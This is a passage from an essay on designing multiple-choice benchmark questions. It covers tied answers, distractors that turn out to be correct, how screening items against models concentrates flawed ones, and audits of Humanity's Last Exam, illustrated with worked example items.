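Soft labels also need many more people. If half the population would choose an option, the share in a sample of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and even with 100 people the typical error is 5 points. Some of the spread isn't worth keeping, because a model gains nothing by learning to imitate the mistakes crowdworkers make when they are tired. Basile and colleagues trace disagreement to differences between people, ambiguity in the material and the circumstances of the moment, which include lapses of attention.

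*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower case for keeping the spread of human answers. In the study, 117 people rated the options of 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on a slider from 0 to 100. Their answers agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time on average, and 68% of the time on Social IQa. One item asks whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The label is "unsupportive", but the average rating was 69 out of 100 on the supportive side. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the distribution of human answers when a benchmark is meant to measure human-like judgement, especially on subjective matters such as humour and morals. They exclude tasks like proving theorems, where there is a correct answer and copying human errors would be a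 mistake.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) drops the fixed answer key. The study asked 2,046 people about a set of statements and measured a person's or a model's common sense by how well their answers agreed with other people's. This is reasonable if common sense means the beliefs that a community shares, but it would be a poor way to mark a chemistry exam, where the correct answers don't depend on what most people believe.

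How to handle a tie therefore depends on what kind it is. If half of all test-takers choose "zero" and half choose "does not change", we learn nothing about chemistry or people from the split, and the only sensible response is to replace the distractor. We do learn something about what people expect from a split over Ash's feelings, so that question is worth keeping if the benchmark tests whether a model can predict those expectations. If it tests whether a model can draw the right conclusion from a story, the writer should repair the story.

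### Letting test-takers select every correct option

A benchmark can also give credit for both answers. *MMLU-Pro+* (2024) does this in a single-choice format by adding options of the form "Both X and Y are correct". In some items, the added option pairs the original key with a second correct answer that GPT-4o supplied. In others, it pairs the key with a wrong answer, so a model can't succeed by always choosing "both".

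SATA-BENCH, named after the instruction "select all that apply", contains 1,604 questions with at least two correct answers each. A team at Amazon adapted it from six existing datasets, which cover reading comprehension, news, biotechnology events, toxic language, biomedical articles and European Union laws. In several of these datasets, annotators had tagged documents with every topic that applied. The team used those topics as the correct options and drew the distractors at random from the topics the annotators had not selected.

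It then removed near-duplicates, questions with vague words such as "several", "probably" or "significant", and texts that were too easy or too hard to read. Five people judged whether each remaining question was clearly written, and the team kept those that more than 80% of them (taken literally, all five) considered clear.

In the last check, at least two experienced annotators worked through each question, and a third settled disagreements. They could see the original answer and the answers of four unnamed language models. They were told to try each question before looking at these answers, but the answers may still have influenced them. The published counts don't quite add up. The check reduced 1,650 questions to 1,604, a drop of 46, but the paper lists 47 discarded for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 more for quality.

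The team tested 27 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, OpenAI's o3, selected every correct option and no others on 41.8% of the questions. People without expert knowledge did so on 17.9%. Of the options o3 selected, 87.5% were correct, and it found 81% of all the correct options.

If a select-all question is scored by exact matching, a model that judges each of 15 options correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole set right only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). A model can therefore score low on a select-all test even if it knows the individual options well.

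Most models also chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one too few on average, and no model chose the right number of options on more than 48% of the questions. The team suspects that exposure to tests with a single correct answer caused this. When the team told three models how many options were correct in each question, their average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. Asking them to consider the options one by one didn't help.

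Test-takers know that an ordinary multiple-choice question has one correct option, but they don't know how many a select-all question has. A benchmark that switches formats to deal with ties therefore also tests whether they can judge how many options are correct, and its new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The switch also wouldn't fix every tied item. In the question about Ash's retaken test, all three options might count as correct, and a model could get full marks by selecting everything.

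Select-all items still need distractors that are wrong. The European Union laws in SATA-BENCH come from a collection with 7,201 possible topics, and a typical law has about five. The annotator who chose those topics did not necessarily consider and reject all the rest. Most topics drawn at random will be unrelated to the law, but occasionally one will fit.

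## Distractors that turn out to be correct

A human writer can check every option and still produce a second correct answer. The writer usually starts with a fact, turns it into a question and then adds wrong options. By then the writer knows what the question is supposed to mean and compares each distractor with that meaning alone. For example, someone who wrote "Which of these metals is the heaviest?" with equal volumes in mind would not notice that tin could be correct under another reading. Test-takers have only the words on the page, and some of them will choose a reading that makes a distractor correct.

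### Where the second reading comes from

A distractor can turn out to be correct when a word in the stem has two senses. Suppose an item asks "Which of these fruits is a berry?" and offers a strawberry, a banana, an apple and a peach. A writer using the everyday sense keys the strawberry and considers the banana an easy distractor. But in botany, a banana is a berry and a strawberry isn't. The writer can replace the banana with a plum, which isn't a berry in either sense, or add "in botany" to the stem and change the key to the banana. Translators can cause the same problem by choosing a word that has an extra sense in the new language.

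A distractor can also be correct because the stem leaves out a place, a date or a population. "How old must a person be to buy beer?" might offer 16, 18, 21 and 25, with 21 as the key. The answer is 18 in Britain and 16 in Germany, and parts of India have set the limit at 25, so every distractor has been correct somewhere. Adding "in the United States" fixes the item. Similarly, "How tall is the average adult?" must specify a sex, a country and a year.

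Specialists know exceptions that the question writer may not know. An item that asks which animal is warm-blooded could have a dolphin as the key and a tuna, an iguana and a bullfrog as distractors. Most fish are about as cold as the water around them, but bluefin tuna keep their swimming muscles much warmer. Replacing the tuna with a cod removes the problem. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed questions from four medical benchmarks. One item gives surgical drainage as the treatment of choice, but the physician noted that patients should also receive antibiotics, so antibiotics would be a risky distractor for that item.

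Some distractors are true statements that the writer didn't expect anyone to take as answers. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) reprints the CommonsenseQA item "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?" The key is "meow", and the distractors include "sleep all day", "shed fur" and "live many years". Cats can do all of these. The writer presumably wanted a substitute for talking, but the stem doesn't limit the answer to that. "Since a cat can't talk, how can it call its owner?" would leave meowing as the only sensible answer. The Schreyer Institute's advice to use true statements as distractors is safe only when the stem is specific enough that those statements clearly don't answer it.

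A distractor can also become correct after the question is written. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found that SelfAware, a question set from 2023, still listed China as the world's most populated country, although India has overtaken it. In a multiple-choice version, India would have been an obvious distractor. Runners-up are tempting distractors because they are close to being right, which also makes them the options most likely to become right later.

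One event can change many answers at once. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a benchmark built around Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, and it stores the old answers for comparison. The reform merged the province around the resort of Vũng Tàu into neighbouring Ho Chi Minh City. An older question about where Vũng Tàu is could easily have had Ho Chi Minh City as a distractor, which would now be correct. Adding "in 2024" to the stem would keep the old key correct.

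Facts go out of date more often in some subjects than in others. Jiang and colleagues studied five factual question sets and found that, by July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers can change over time had outdated answers. They found the current answers with an automated search, which was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked.

Outdated facts seem to matter much less in medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used language models to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions. After a second review, 125 questions still looked faulty. The audit classed 63 as ambiguous, 37 as having another equally defensible answer, 22 as having a wrong key and only 3 as having an outdated one. Most of the 612 were questions on which the leading models disagreed or which every model tested got wrong, so the share of faulty questions is a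 poor guide to the share in medical benchmarks generally.

### Why distractors are harder to write than the key

One good source is usually enough to support a key. For a distractor, the writer has to establish that it is false on every reasonable reading, and textbooks seldom list what isn't so. A four-option item therefore has one claim to prove and three to disprove. If each distractor has a 5% chance of being correct on some reasonable reading, independently of the others, then

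P(at least one distractor is correct) = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

In a one-best-answer item, the writer only has to show that each distractor is worse than the key, but that still takes three comparisons.

For *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021), annotators went through nearly 11,000 questions and wrote facts that supported the key and facts that showed why each distractor was wrong or less suitable. Three judges then rated samples of these explanations and gave full marks to 83% of the justifications for keys but only 67% of the refutations of distractors.

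One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The key is "air", and the distractors include "outside" and "park". A frisbee in play is often in all three places at once. The annotator objects to both distractors because a frisbee can be there even when nobody is playing. That is a reason to prefer "air", but it doesn't show that the other two are false.

The annotators marked only 32 questions as ambiguous. This is weak evidence that the rest were sound, because the annotators could see the answer key and their job was to defend it.

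An absurd distractor may also be the best answer when the stem asks for something odd, unlikely or untrue. *VarBench* (2024) lists problems in CommonsenseQA, including the question "What would vinyl be an odd thing to replace?" The key is "wallpaper", and two of the distractors are "pants" and "cheese". Vinyl would be a poor replacement for those too, and replacing cheese with it would be much odder than replacing wallpaper.

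### When a hard distractor becomes a second answer

Exam boards want distractors that are wrong but plausible. ACVIM says in its guidelines that incorrect answers should "look correct to the less knowledgeable". The common pitfalls listed in Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) include ambiguous distractors and options that are too easy to dismiss. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes a traditional rule of thumb that each distractor should attract at least about 5% of test-takers, except on very easy questions.

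*Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2023) treats incorrectness as binary and plausibility as a matter of degree. A writer who makes a distractor a little more plausible with each draft may therefore not notice when it becomes correct.

A question might ask "What causes the ocean tides?", with the Moon's gravity as the key. "Earthquakes" would fool few people. "Wind" is more tempting, because storms can raise the sea by several metres, but tides also rise and fall in calm weather. "The Sun's gravity" would tempt people who know some physics, and it is correct, because the Sun also affects the tides, a little under half as much as the Moon does.

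The writer can keep this distractor by asking what contributes most to the tides. "Most" isn't subjective here, because physicists can calculate both effects. "Wind" is harder to judge, and even the experts who reviewed questions for *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a public-health benchmark, found it hard to decide how distinct the options had to be.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in CommonsenseQA. Some of its questions have several correct answers, which *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration* attributes partly to the deliberate collection of challenging wrong options.

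### Tying each distractor to a passage

Reading tests allow a stricter method, because the passage limits what counts as evidence. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, proposed a design in which every distractor has a defined relation to the passage. The annotator marks a *critical span*, the part of the text that contains the information needed for the answer. The four options then have fixed roles:

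- A, the key, follows from the critical span, usually in different words.
- B is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- C draws on another part of the passage, called the *distractor span*, and may state a fact that is true but doesn't answer the question.
- D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

Berzak and colleagues used this design for the test set OneStopQA. One of its passages is about the 1961 Convention on Drugs, which governs international drugs policy. Bolivia won an exemption that lets its indigenous people chew coca leaves, after arguing that the convention conflicted with its constitution. The question asks for the purpose of the convention, and the keyed answer is to regulate international drugs policy. In option B, the purpose is to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca, which confuses the convention with the exemption. In option C,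 it is to discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, and in option D, it is to negotiate extradition agreements for drug traffickers, which the passage never mentions.

OneStopQA has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, with each paragraph written at three levels of difficulty. After a second annotator reviewed the drafts, 32 people tried each question online. They guessed the answer from the question and its options, then read the paragraph and answered again. The team revisited a question if more than 60% guessed the key before reading or fewer than 50% chose it afterwards. They also revisited any distractor that more than 30% chose after reading.

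Berzak and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the critical spans. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, answered 86% of the questions correctly when it was trained and tested with full paragraphs. Without the critical spans it scored 41%, not much better than the 37% it scored with no paragraph.

The team then compared OneStopQA with RACE, a much larger collection of questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students. Three online judges looked at each question with its passage and options, and said whether it had one correct answer, several or none. All three agreed that there was no single correct answer for 18.3% of the RACE questions, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. The RACE figure was 8.0% for middle school and 22.5% for high school, and the overall figure matches their average weighted by each level's share of the test set. RACE's creators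 had estimated that 5.5% of its questions were invalid.

Because all three judges had to agree, the figure leaves out questions that only one or two of them doubted. It also includes questions with no correct answer as well as those with several. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed roles on OneStopQA's advantage, because its questions had also been through a pilot and several rounds of revision, and its passages are less than half as long as RACE's.

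A recent score also casts doubt on the RACE figure. Berzak and colleagues estimated from the judges' answers that improvements above 88.8% on RACE would probably mean little, but *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports 96.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges may have rejected some questions that do have a best answer, or the model may have learned the RACE writers' preferences or seen the questions in training. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, a much older model, had seen 45% of RACE's test set.

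### What happens without a passage

STARC's roles apply only to questions about a text. B and C refer to parts of the passage, and a writer can check that the passage doesn't support D by reading about a hundred words. But D may be true outside the passage. The real 1961 convention contains a provision on extradition, so a specialist who saw the question on its own might find some merit in D, although the key would still be better. The tuna question has no text to search, so the writer has to check each distractor against whatever an expert might know.

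Even with a passage, the design suits only some questions. Its guidelines discourage questions that require speculation beyond the text, which would exclude the one about how Ash feels after retaking the test.

In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers as they read OneStopQA's passages and answered its questions. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses those recordings as a reference for people who learned English as a second language.

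Several later benchmarks also define how distractors should relate to a text, though it isn't clear that any of them took the idea from STARC. The closest is *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), which gives its three distractors the roles of plausible, opposite and irrelevant, whereas STARC's guidelines advise against making B the opposite of the key. *BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021) describes a dataset whose distractors are phrases from the text, so they look relevant but could also be correct.

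The instructions in *Multiview Contextual Commonsense Inference* (2022) offer more protection, because each wrong answer must contradict something in a dialogue. In *DisastQA* (2026), a disaster management benchmark, a distractor only has to be plausible and unsupported by the reference passage. An unsupported statement may still be true, so the question should make clear that the answer must come from the passage. The abridged rules for writers in *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), a reading test in 122 language variants, set no fixed roles, but they encourage writers to add "According to the passage..." when a question might be ambiguous.

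### Checking one item, distractor by distractor

A writer without a passage can still give a reason for each distractor. The first step is to write down why the distractor is false. The writer then looks for a circumstance that would make it true and changes the stem to rule that circumstance out. Here is a draft item with 70 as the key:

What is a normal heart rate, in beats per minute?

- A. 40
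- B. 70
- C. 95
- D. 130

| Distractor | Why it is false | What would make it true | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Below the usual adult range of 60 to 100 | The person is a trained endurance athlete | Exclude endurance training |
| 95 | No reason found, since it is within the range | Nothing more is needed | Replace the option |
| 130 | Above the usual adult range at rest | The person is a newborn, has a fever or is exercising | Specify a healthy adult at rest |

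The distractor 95 is also correct. The writer chose it because it is higher than most people's resting heart rate, but doctors still consider it normal. Asking for the average rate would make 95 wrong, but it would also change what the item tests, so replacing 95 with 180 is simpler.

The new option needs the same check. A healthy adult's heart rate can reach 180 during hard exercise, but the words "at rest" already rule that out. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* combined the options of several questions into one list. Each option had originally been checked only against its own question, so it had to be checked against the other questions too.

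The revised item reads:

What is a normal heart rate, in beats per minute, for a healthy adult at rest who does no endurance training?

- A. 40
- B. 70
- C. 130
- D. 180

The stem is now rather long. The writer could drop the words about training by replacing 40 with 20, because even elite athletes' hearts don't normally beat that slowly. The item would also be easier, since fewer people would choose 20.

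The writer has to stop looking for exceptions at some point. A healthy person's heart may slow to nearly 40 beats per minute during deep sleep, but few readers would take "at rest" to mean asleep. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) let annotators mark an option "Maybe" if it was plausible only on a rare or contrived reading, and a third reviewer then decided. A writer working alone can mark doubtful circumstances in the same way and ask a colleague about them. The colleague should also see the rest of the table, because a writer who doesn't know that athletes can have slow heart rates won't see a problem with 40.

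## Why the demand for hard questions produces flawed ones

The heart-rate item became easier when its writer replaced 40 with 20. A teacher might accept the easier version, but many benchmark builders want questions that strong models get wrong, so they may ask the writer for a harder one.

### A brief that pulls two ways

A more tempting distractor can turn out to be correct, as happened with the tides question. The risk is greater when the distractor has to mislead a strong model, because strong models seldom choose plainly false options. The writer then has little room between a distractor that is too easy to rule out and one that is also correct.

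Suppose a writer starts with this item, with A as the key:

What causes the seasons on Earth?

- A. The tilt of Earth's axis
- B. Earth's changing distance from the Sun
- C. Ocean currents
- D. The Moon's gravity

Any recent model will choose A. The writer then replaces "ocean currents" with "the changing angle of sunlight", and the model chooses C. But C is now also correct, because the tilt causes the seasons largely by changing the angle at which sunlight reaches each hemisphere. The writer knows only that the model missed the question, as it would have with a good distractor, so the change looks like a success.

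Payment can make this worse. Suppose each draft takes an hour and a company pays $50 for every item that its model misses. If the model misses 10% of sound drafts and 50% of drafts with two equally good options, a writer earns an average of $5 an hour from sound drafts and $25 from those with two equally good options. A writer earns the full $50 from drafts with a wrong answer key if the model always chooses the right answer. Even writers who don't cheat can respond to this incentive by writing more of whatever the company accepts.

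A quota adds time pressure. A writer who needs ten accepted items by the end of the week has little reason to spend a day looking for circumstances that would make a distractor true. A bonus for items that several models miss would widen the pay gap between flawed and sound items, because the models are more likely to all miss a flawed item than a sound one.

### How screening concentrates flaws

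Screening raises the share of flawed items even if writers ignore the money. If 50 of 1,000 drafts (5%) have two equally good options, then at the same miss rates the model misses 25 of them and 95 of the 950 sound drafts. A builder who keeps only the missed items has 120, of which 25 (about 21%) are flawed. If the 50 flawed drafts have wrong keys instead, the model is marked wrong on all of them, and they make up 50 of the 145 kept items (about 34%).

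The general formula is

flawed share of kept items = (p × f) ÷ (p × f + (1 − p) × s)

where p is the flawed share of the drafts, f is the chance that the model misses a flawed item, and s is the chance that it misses a sound one. Screening multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound items by f ÷ s, which is 5 for the tied items and 10 for the wrong keys. It has no effect on the ratio if f and s are equal. For example, a model that guesses at random among four options misses 75% of all items, sound or flawed, so 5% of the kept items would be flawed, as in the drafts.

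A stronger model misses fewer sound questions, but its extra knowledge doesn't help it choose between two equally good options and makes it more likely to reject a wrong key. In the table, p stays at 5%, and f stays at 50% for ties and 100% for wrong keys.

| Sound items the model misses | Flawed share of kept items, if the flaw is a tie | Flawed share of kept items, if the flaw is a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
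| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% | 21% |
| 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 2% | 57% | 72% |
| 1% | 72% | 84% |

The figures for ties may be too high for a model that has learned question writers' habits, because it might pick the keyed answer more than half the time.

Requiring two models to miss each item has a similar effect to using one stronger model. If their errors are independent, both models miss 1% of the sound items and 25% of the tied ones, and the tied share of the kept items rises from 21% to 57%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the actual rise would be smaller.

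The formula also applies to a single writer who keeps drafting new versions of a question until the model answers one wrong. If each new version has a 5% chance of containing a tie, the version the model gets wrong has a 21% chance of containing one.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of this reasoning because its organisers published their procedure and others have audited the result. Most of its questions require a short answer that matches the key, and the rest are multiple-choice.

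Contributors had to test their questions on leading models before submitting them. They tested text-only questions on six models, including GPT-4o and o1, and questions with images on four. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the organisers' paper published in *Nature*, every model had to get a short-answer question wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess.

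This rule is much more likely to reject a multiple-choice item with two equally good options than one with a wrong key. If six models choose independently at random between the two good options, at most one picks the key, and the item passes, about 11% of the time. If all six prefer the same option, the item passes half the time. An item with a wrong key passes every time if the models know the right answer. In the short-answer format, it will usually pass even if they don't, because a model is unlikely to give the same wrong number or name by chance.

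The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 (roughly 19%) stumped the models and went to reviewers. If 3% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. The real figure is unknown, partly because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

Only contributors with accepted questions could receive the prizes and co-authorship. The organisers picked the prizewinners, which gave contributors a reason to care about quality as well as difficulty, but a single accepted question was enough for co-authorship. The organisers also encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Such changes make lucky guesses less likely, but each one could also introduce a flaw.

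Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions. The 13,000 submissions became 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

However, Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can notice in that time that "best" has no stated criterion, but can seldom check a graduate-level derivation. The review was therefore weakest at catching wrong answer keys, which were also the flaw most likely to survive the screening.

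### What the audits found

Before release, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions. The students often objected to questions whose answers depended on rounded numbers or whose contributors had low acceptance rates. The organisers removed or revised similar questions, audited another 200, and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the estimate by about 5 percentage points either way.

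In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published a less favourable audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research. About 29% of the questions had answers that conflicted with the literature or were misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of 149 questions.

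The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper that a review of a biology, chemistry and health subset proposed by FutureHouse found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if every question that even one expert objected to were counted. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed, which is a good argument for using several reviewers. But the organisers' audits also consulted the question's author before settling an objection, and authors have an interest in defending their questions.

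The organisers also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature. Someone who compares the answers with published research could therefore mark a correct one as wrong. But the rules required contributors to give answers that experts in the field would accept, and experts have little basis for accepting an answer they can't check.

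The organisers' third argument concerns only multiple-choice questions, some of which ask for the most plausible of the listed options. They say that some outside reviewers looked for support for an open-ended answer instead of comparing the options. That would be a mistake in reviewing a one-best-answer question, as the metals question showed. The argument holds if experts agree on which option is most plausible, but the published disagreement rates don't show whether experts do, because the rates combine both question formats.

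A larger check followed in February 2026, when Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*) had experts examine all 2,500 questions with help from language models. They approved 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The nearly three-quarters not approved as released were not necessarily wrong. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and "uncertain" means that the experts could not settle the matter with the evidence and expertise they had.

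The accuracy figures allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the full set and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer changed. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or about 26%, of the full set. The same calculation gives the same share for four other models. Some of these changes only corrected notation, but the uncertain questions may contain further errors.

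The large gains don't prove that the revisions were right. Models proposed some of the corrections, and the prompt for repairing a question included earlier model responses. Experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes deferred to a mistaken consensus among models, accuracy would have risen in those cases too.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

If screening is more likely to keep questions with wrong keys than ambiguous ones, wrong keys should be especially common among the faults in the finished benchmark, and the evidence suggests they are. Zhai and colleagues found that, among the questions that did not pass their first check, most problem statements were valid but only about half of the answers were. Most of the faulty answers they revised were incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up about 70% of the answer faults in chemistry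 and 97% in biology and medicine.

But they tried to revise questions only in fields where experts could reliably establish the right answer, and they left questions with unresolved ambiguity in the uncertain group. Ambiguity is therefore probably under-represented among the revised questions.

It can also be hard to tell an incorrect answer from an ambiguous question. In one technique, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because a computer may round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues classed that answer as incorrect and changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory. A contributor thinking of real hardware could reasonably call the question ambiguous instead. Adding "in theory" or "in practice"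 to the question would make clear which answer is correct.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, separate the two faults in a sample of only short-answer questions. They closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue requires an assumption about the maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

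That short-answer question has the same fault as a multiple-choice item with an ambiguous distractor. A multiple-choice version could avoid the problem by leaving out the answer based on 1 million cycles, but the short-answer version has to state the assumption. Neither FutureHouse's 29% nor the results from Zhai and colleagues separate the two formats. Since three-quarters of the benchmark is short-answer, the audits are better evidence that screening concentrates wrong answer keys than that it concentrates faulty distractors.

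The audits also can't show how much screening contributed to the problem. Nobody has published an error rate for the roughly 57,000 attempts that failed the screen, and graduate-level questions would contain mistakes even if nobody had tested them on a model.

### Why builders screen anyway

Easy questions reveal little about strong models. By the time Humanity's Last Exam appeared, leading models scored more than 90% on MMLU. If two models both answer the same 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, only the other 100 can show which is better, and any flawed questions among those 100 will strongly affect the comparison.

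Screening also saves expert time. At five minutes each, reviewers would need more than 5,800 hours to read all 70,000 attempts once, compared with about 1,100 hours for the 13,000 that passed. Builders could instead test difficulty on people, as GPQA did with experts and non-experts on its science questions, but this costs more per question. They could also make old questions harder by adding distractors, as MMLU-Pro did, but a new distractor may also be correct.

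Humanity's Last Exam did not filter its finished questions again, and kept the ones that models answered correctly. Removing them would have lowered the models' scores but further raised the share of flawed questions.

### Checking what passes and what fails

Review after screening has to be strict just to undo the damage. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the 120 kept items include 25 ties. A reviewer who rejects 20 of these and no sound items leaves 5 ties among 100 items, which is the original 5%. So the reviewer must catch 80% of the ties to bring the flaw rate back to where it started. For wrong keys the figure is 90%. In general,

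required catch rate = 1 − s ÷ f

At these catch rates, the company that pays $50 per accepted item would also pay the same per hour for sound and flawed drafts if it paid only after the review. Under any less strict arrangement, writers would still earn more per hour from flawed drafts.

If reviewers catch the same share of flaws either way, reviewing before the screening gives the same final flaw rate as reviewing after it, but reviewers have to read 1,000 drafts instead of 120. Reviewing afterwards also lets them see the models' answers.

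Using several screening models helps if the builder reads their answers instead of just counting the misses. If five models all choose the same distractor, someone should check whether it is right. If they split between the key and one distractor, the two may be equally good. If their answers scatter, the question may simply be hard.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used models' wrong answers to look for flawed questions. The researchers took questions from existing statistics exams and manually reviewed every multiple-choice item that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such items. The other reviewed items were difficult, relied on images or referred to other questions.

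A builder should also audit a random sample of the rejected items. In the example, 25 of the 880 drafts that the model answered correctly are ties, which is about 3%, compared with 21% of the kept items. A gap like that would suggest that screening concentrates flaws. If both groups had high flaw rates, the writers would probably need better instructions or more time.

Benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions also need audits that cover both the questions models miss and the ones they get right. A model can match a wrong key because it makes the same mistake as the question's writer, or pick the keyed option by luck when two options are equally good. Auditors who examine only the questions that models miss will correct errors that lowered scores but not errors that raised them.

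Some errors will survive until release, and fixing them later has drawbacks. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor recommends regular audits with AI and numbered versions, so that researchers need to rerun models only on the questions that changed. A benchmark maintainer replied in the comments that rerunning old models is difficult because companies often withdraw them, and that frequent changes make it harder to compare results over time. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam ran a bug bounty after release and plan a regularly updated fork called HLE-Rolling.

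## Instructions, feedback and revision for question writers

Organisers have good reason to look for flaws while writers are still drafting questions. A writer can often fix a draft in a few minutes, but correcting a released benchmark requires publishing a new version and rerunning models.

### Controls that act during writing

Nearly all instructions for writers require each item to have exactly one correct answer. This rule alone does little to prevent flawed items, because a writer who has overlooked a second correct answer believes the item already complies. Pairs of bad and good examples are more useful. An organiser could show the question "Which of these drinks contains caffeine?" with coffee as the key and milk, lemonade and decaffeinated tea as distractors, and explain that decaffeinated tea still contains a little caffeine. The good version would replace the decaffeinated tea with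 apple juice.

Organisers can also make writers pass a test before they start. They can show applicants both versions of the caffeine item and ask which is less ambiguous, which tests whether applicants can see a flaw in someone else's question. Flaws in your own questions are harder to see, so a test is more informative if applicants also have to write some.

Another control is to require writers to give a reason or source for the key. This exposes keys they only half remember, and it can expose subjective superlatives, since there is usually nothing to cite for "best". But a source confirming that coffee contains caffeine won't reveal the problem with decaffeinated tea as a distractor, so the requirement has to cover distractors too, as it did in the heart-rate table.

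Feedback saves the most work when it comes early. A writer who misunderstands a rule will keep breaking it, so comments on the first ten items may prevent the same mistake in the next ninety. The organiser can reject a flawed item or return it for revision. Rejection is quick, but a writer who isn't told the reason may repeat the mistake. Revision keeps the idea and lets the writer learn the rule, but someone has to check the new version because it can have the same flaw. For example, replacing the decaffeinated tea with hot chocolate would not fix the item, since cocoa contains caffeine.

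### A randomised trial from 2021

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) compared several of these controls in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. They randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, to four groups. All the workers read short passages and wrote two four-option questions about each. They all received the same instructions, with good and bad examples, so the trial can't show how much examples help.

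The baseline group received nothing else. The justification group also had to explain, in one to three sentences, how to reach the right answer and what made the question challenging.

The other two groups went through training. In two quizzes, workers compared pairs of questions and chose the one that was less ambiguous, more difficult or more creative, or that had better distractors. They then wrote four questions for experts to grade, and the top 60% moved on to three practice rounds. After each round, the workers learned how their scores compared with the average and which of their questions graders had found ambiguous, and the top 80% continued. Experts graded every round in one group but only the first round in the other, where the best workers graded the rest. Of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial, about a fifth qualified to write the final questions.

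Other crowdworkers then answered the questions while able to see the passage, and could mark a question as invalid. The accuracy figures in the table come from a sample of nearly 500 questions per group that ten people answered. Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| | Baseline | Justification | Worker feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
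| Questions written | 1,558 | 1,534 | 1,600 | 1,580 |
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |
| Discarded as invalid or disputed | 4.2% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Agreement among people answering | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of people's majority answer | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 80.6% |

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions for models. The clearest evidence comes from questions on which people agreed unanimously, since few of those can be ambiguous. On these questions, RoBERTa trailed people by 13.9 percentage points in the expert group and 7.0 in the baseline group. UnifiedQA, a stronger model, trailed by 6.7 and 2.9 points. Both models are long out of date, so the ranking of the four methods matters more now than the exact gaps.

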